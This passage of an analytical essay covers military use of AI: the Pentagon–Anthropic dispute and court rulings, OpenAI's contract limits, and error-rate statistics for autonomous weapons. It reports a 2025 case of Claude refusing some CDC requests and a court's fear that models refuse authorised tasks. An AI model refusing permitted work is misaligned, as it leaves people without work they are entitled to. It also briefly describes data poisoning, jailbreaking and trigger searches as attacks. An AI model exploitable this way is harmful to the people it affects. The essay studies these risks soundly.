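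However, Michael's examples support autonomy in a few defensive weapons, not putting a language model such as Claude in charge of them. According to SecurityWeek, he argued that an autonomous counterattack on the missile carries little risk, since it takes place in space and is aimed only at an incoming weapon. In another example, a laser protects sleeping soldiers from drones. Both tasks call for fast tracking and aiming, which specialised software can do without a language model.

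A promise to use a model lawfully also does not specify how reliable the model must be, because the law of war sets no maximum error rate. The Pentagon would decide that through its own testing, under rules it can rewrite. Michael said the military was developing procedures that would allow different levels of autonomy depending on the risk.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them. If Anthropic refused, he would either declare it a "supply chain risk", a legal category aimed at sabotage by adversaries, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei pointed out that Hegseth was treating Claude as a danger to national security in the first threat and as essential to it in the second. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President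 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving the military six months to phase them out.

### What other companies accepted

Michael said that Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's company xAI had agreed to the Pentagon's terms. OpenAI has published part of its agreement, which permits "all lawful purposes" subject to applicable law and established safety protocols. OpenAI (2026) nevertheless says it rules out three uses, including directing autonomous weapons systems.

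OpenAI relies mainly on technical limits to enforce this. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War*, its models run only in the cloud and not on "edge devices", meaning computers on the drone or vehicle itself. OpenAI also runs its own safety software, including classifiers that look for forbidden uses, though these can make mistakes too. The cloud-only limit is a real obstacle for a drone that has to keep working when an enemy jams its radio, but a drone with a good connection could still receive commands from a distant data centre. The limit also doesn't stop a model from recommending targets to an officer.

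The contract may protect less than OpenAI believes. OpenAI maintains that it locks in the current laws on autonomous weapons, so later changes would not loosen its limits. In *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (2026), Howard and Versweyveld conclude from the published wording and 150 years of Supreme Court decisions that OpenAI appears to be wrong. If they are right, the contract will permit more uses whenever the law does.

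### Two courts and two rulings

Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws, and the company challenged each designation in a different court.

Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, finding that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising its views on AI. The Pentagon had warned in a memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a war, and that the model might "drift". The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that a deployed model cannot change on its own and that the company can neither see how the military uses it nor shut it down. The restrictions existed only in the contract. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model.

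The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the military considered authorised and necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). He also described the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down during important operations, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

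The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar it from defence work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic argues that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, as summarised in Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, but as of that article's publication on 20 November, the court had not announced a decision.

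The majority in Washington worries that a model will refuse to work in the middle of an operation, like a dud, while Anthropic worries that it will attack the wrong target and do unintended harm, like a shell that explodes too early. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude did refuse some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. Fuze designers set separate limits on duds and early explosions, and engineers could do the same for a model's refusals and false outputs. Neither ruling depended on such figures, because the judges were deciding how far the government may go in punishing or excluding a supplier, not whether Claude is reliable enough for a weapon.

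### Machines that err less than people

Soldiers also attack the wrong targets, so one can argue that a machine only has to do better than they do. If soldiers made a wrong strike in 3% of engagements and a machine did so in 1%, rejecting the machine because it isn't perfect would mean 20 more wrong strikes per 1,000 engagements. A machine also doesn't get tired or angry, and it can wait for a clearer view when a frightened soldier might shoot.

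In a 2024 article that Cummings criticises, Elbaum and Panter urge armies to let AI "function without excessive human intervention when the shooting starts". They consider human control "often more nominal than real". They seem to be right about some systems, since the Patriot crew had one minute to decide and the disputed Lavender account describes 20 seconds per target. But weak human control is also a reason to give people more time and better information. It justifies removing them only where more time is impossible or the machine does better alone.

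Applying the comparative standard requires measuring human and machine error rates under the same conditions. In the 2024 Pentagon data, human analysts identified objects much more accurately than Maven did. Newer systems may now be more accurate than the analysts, but no published test of a generative model in combat shows this. The comparison should also include people working with simpler software, since armies can choose that instead of an unaided soldier or a language model.

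Even with perfect measurements, a comparison of averages leaves out how the errors are distributed.

### One thousand engagements

Suppose an army carries out 1,000 strikes, each with a 1% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, about 10 strikes will be wrong. Suppose instead that there is a 1% chance of one shared error that makes all 1,000 strikes wrong, and that otherwise every strike is right. The average number of wrong strikes is still 10, since 1% of 1,000 is 10.

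| | Independent errors | One shared error |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of wrong strikes | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of no wrong strikes | 0.004% | 99% |
| Chance of more than 20 | under 0.2% | 1% |
| Chance of 1,000 | practically zero | 1% |

Intermediate cases are also possible. If *n* engagements each have an error probability *p*, and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the number of wrong strikes is

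*np*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, measures the typical distance from the average. It is about 3 strikes if the correlation ρ is 0 and about 99 if ρ is 1. With a correlation of only 0.1, it is about 32, about ten times the figure for independent errors.

Someone who cares only about the average will regard the two systems in the table as equal and prefer either to soldiers who make 30 wrong strikes, but a person who wants to prevent a catastrophe will reject the system with the shared error. Two people can therefore agree on a weapon's average error rate and still disagree about whether to use it.

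A large group of weapons running one model is more likely to share errors than a group of soldiers is. Every copy has the same weights, so a scene that misleads one drone will tend to mislead the others that see it. Soldiers make shared errors too, since they may have had the same training or rely on the same outdated database, as in Minab. But they differ in experience and eyesight, and one may question an order that the others follow.

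Ordinary testing can easily miss the shared error. In 99 campaigns out of 100, the system in the table makes no mistakes and looks much better than the soldiers. More strikes within a campaign don't help, because 1,000 strikes in one campaign amount to a single trial of the shared error. By the 3/*n* rule, testers would need about 300 campaigns without a shared failure to show with 95% confidence that its probability is below 1% per campaign. The campaigns would also have to be independent and resemble future wars.

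Commanders can limit the damage by striking in small batches. If they stop after every 20 strikes to check the results, and notice the shared error at the first check, it causes 20 wrong strikes instead of 1,000. The average number of wrong strikes then falls from 10 to 0.2. Independent errors would still cause about 10 wrong strikes despite the pauses. Checking also reduces the advantage of speed, and it works only if people can quickly find out whom they hit.

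The 1% in the example is the chance that the triggering conditions arise by accident. If an opponent finds an input that causes the error, the chance rises towards 100% on a day the opponent chooses, and the average number of wrong strikes rises from 10 to nearly 1,000. Boulanin describes two ways an opponent might gain such influence. Data poisoning means planting misleading material in the text or images used for training. Jailbreaking means using specially written inputs to get around a model's restrictions. An opponent with a copy of the model can also use a program to search for triggers in private.

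People can be fooled too, and armies have used decoys for centuries. But a decoy that fools one crew may not fool the next, and crews can warn one another. A model with fixed weights will keep making the same error until its developers replace it or change its inputs.

### Different standards for different uses

How certain a weapon should be before it fires depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let *p* be the probability that an object is a real threat. Firing does less expected harm than holding fire if

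*p* × (harm from a missed threat) > (1 − *p*) × (harm from a wrong shot).

Suppose a missile would kill 100 people on a base, and shooting down a friendly jet by mistake would kill its crew of two. Firing is then the better choice when *p* is above 2/102, or about 2%. If a wrong strike on a person does 99 times as much harm as letting a combatant escape, firing is better only when *p* is above 99%. The rule has the same form as the test scoring that penalises wrong answers, and it also depends on an accurate estimate of *p*.

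The comparative standard fits defence against missiles best. Many people can die if a battery holds fire, and people may have only seconds to decide. The reviewer in the earlier example, who needs ten minutes on average to find an error, has only a 14% chance of finding it in 90 seconds. Testers can also launch practice targets and count the hits, and a specialised system is easier to test than a language model. The low threshold still does not justify shooting at everything. Nearly all the aircraft around the Patriot batteries in 2003 were friendly, so the probability that any given one was a missile was far below 2%. An army should therefore set a separate limit on attacks on friendly and civilian aircraft, and test for errors that several batteries could make together.

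Strikes on people need a much stricter standard. Whether a person is a lawful target can depend on facts that no sensor records, such as an intention to surrender, and holding fire is usually less dangerous than it is under missile attack. A lower average error rate than soldiers have is not enough, because one error shared across many weapons could kill hundreds of civilians before anybody notices. Cummings's prohibition is the most defensible rule for using generative models in these strikes, since nobody can yet put an upper limit on either the average error rate or the shared errors. The rule would be easier to defend if it stated what evidence would justify lifting it.

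When a model recommends targets, the error rate that matters is that of the officer and the model together. If officers choose the wrong target in 2% of cases on their own and in 1% with the model's help, the tool has improved the average, and a complete prohibition would lead to more deaths. But testers should also give the model outdated records and planted documents and count how many of the resulting errors officers approve, because a tool that halves ordinary errors could still lead every officer to the same wrong building. Cummings's prohibition covers this use, but Anthropic's limit doesn't. The evidence supports a rule between the two that allows recommendations only when officers have sources they can check and enough time to check them.

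The comparative standard can hardly be applied to nuclear command, because no one has a record of many decisions about nuclear attack, by people or by machines, from which to calculate an error rate. Showing that a model gives a false warning less than once in a billion times, the limit for accidental detonation of a nuclear weapon in normal storage, would take about three billion tests without a failure. A false launch could kill millions, so *p* would have to be closer to 1 than any test of a generative model could establish. The argument from speed is also weaker here, because an intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and a country with missile submarines at sea can still retaliate after it lands. These are good reasons to keep generative models out of the decision altogether.

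### Plans for deployment

The United States plans to expand its use of autonomous weapons before these questions are answered. In June 2026 President Trump directed the military and national security agencies to adopt AI faster, as Weaver (2026) reported in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*. On 30 September Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. Congress must authorise the command.

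A memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the date for the command's initial operational capability. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) lists the memo's main milestones, including guidance on careers in robotics, talks with Congress about the command's powers, and the nomination of a commander by 7 January 2027. None of the milestones Vincent lists concerns testing or reliability. The memo is one page long, and Directive 3000.09 still requires tests, so the Pentagon may have set testing deadlines elsewhere. Vincent also reports no plan to put generative AI in the command's drones.

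The command's mission is to field cheap unmanned systems in large numbers. Thousands of drones with the same software could share an error, whatever kind of AI they use. The command could reduce this risk by sending each new version to a few units first. If 5% of the drones receive an update a month before the rest, a flaw that appears in ordinary use during that month affects at most 5% of the fleet. This precaution works less well against an enemy, who may find the flaw early and wait to exploit it until every drone has it.
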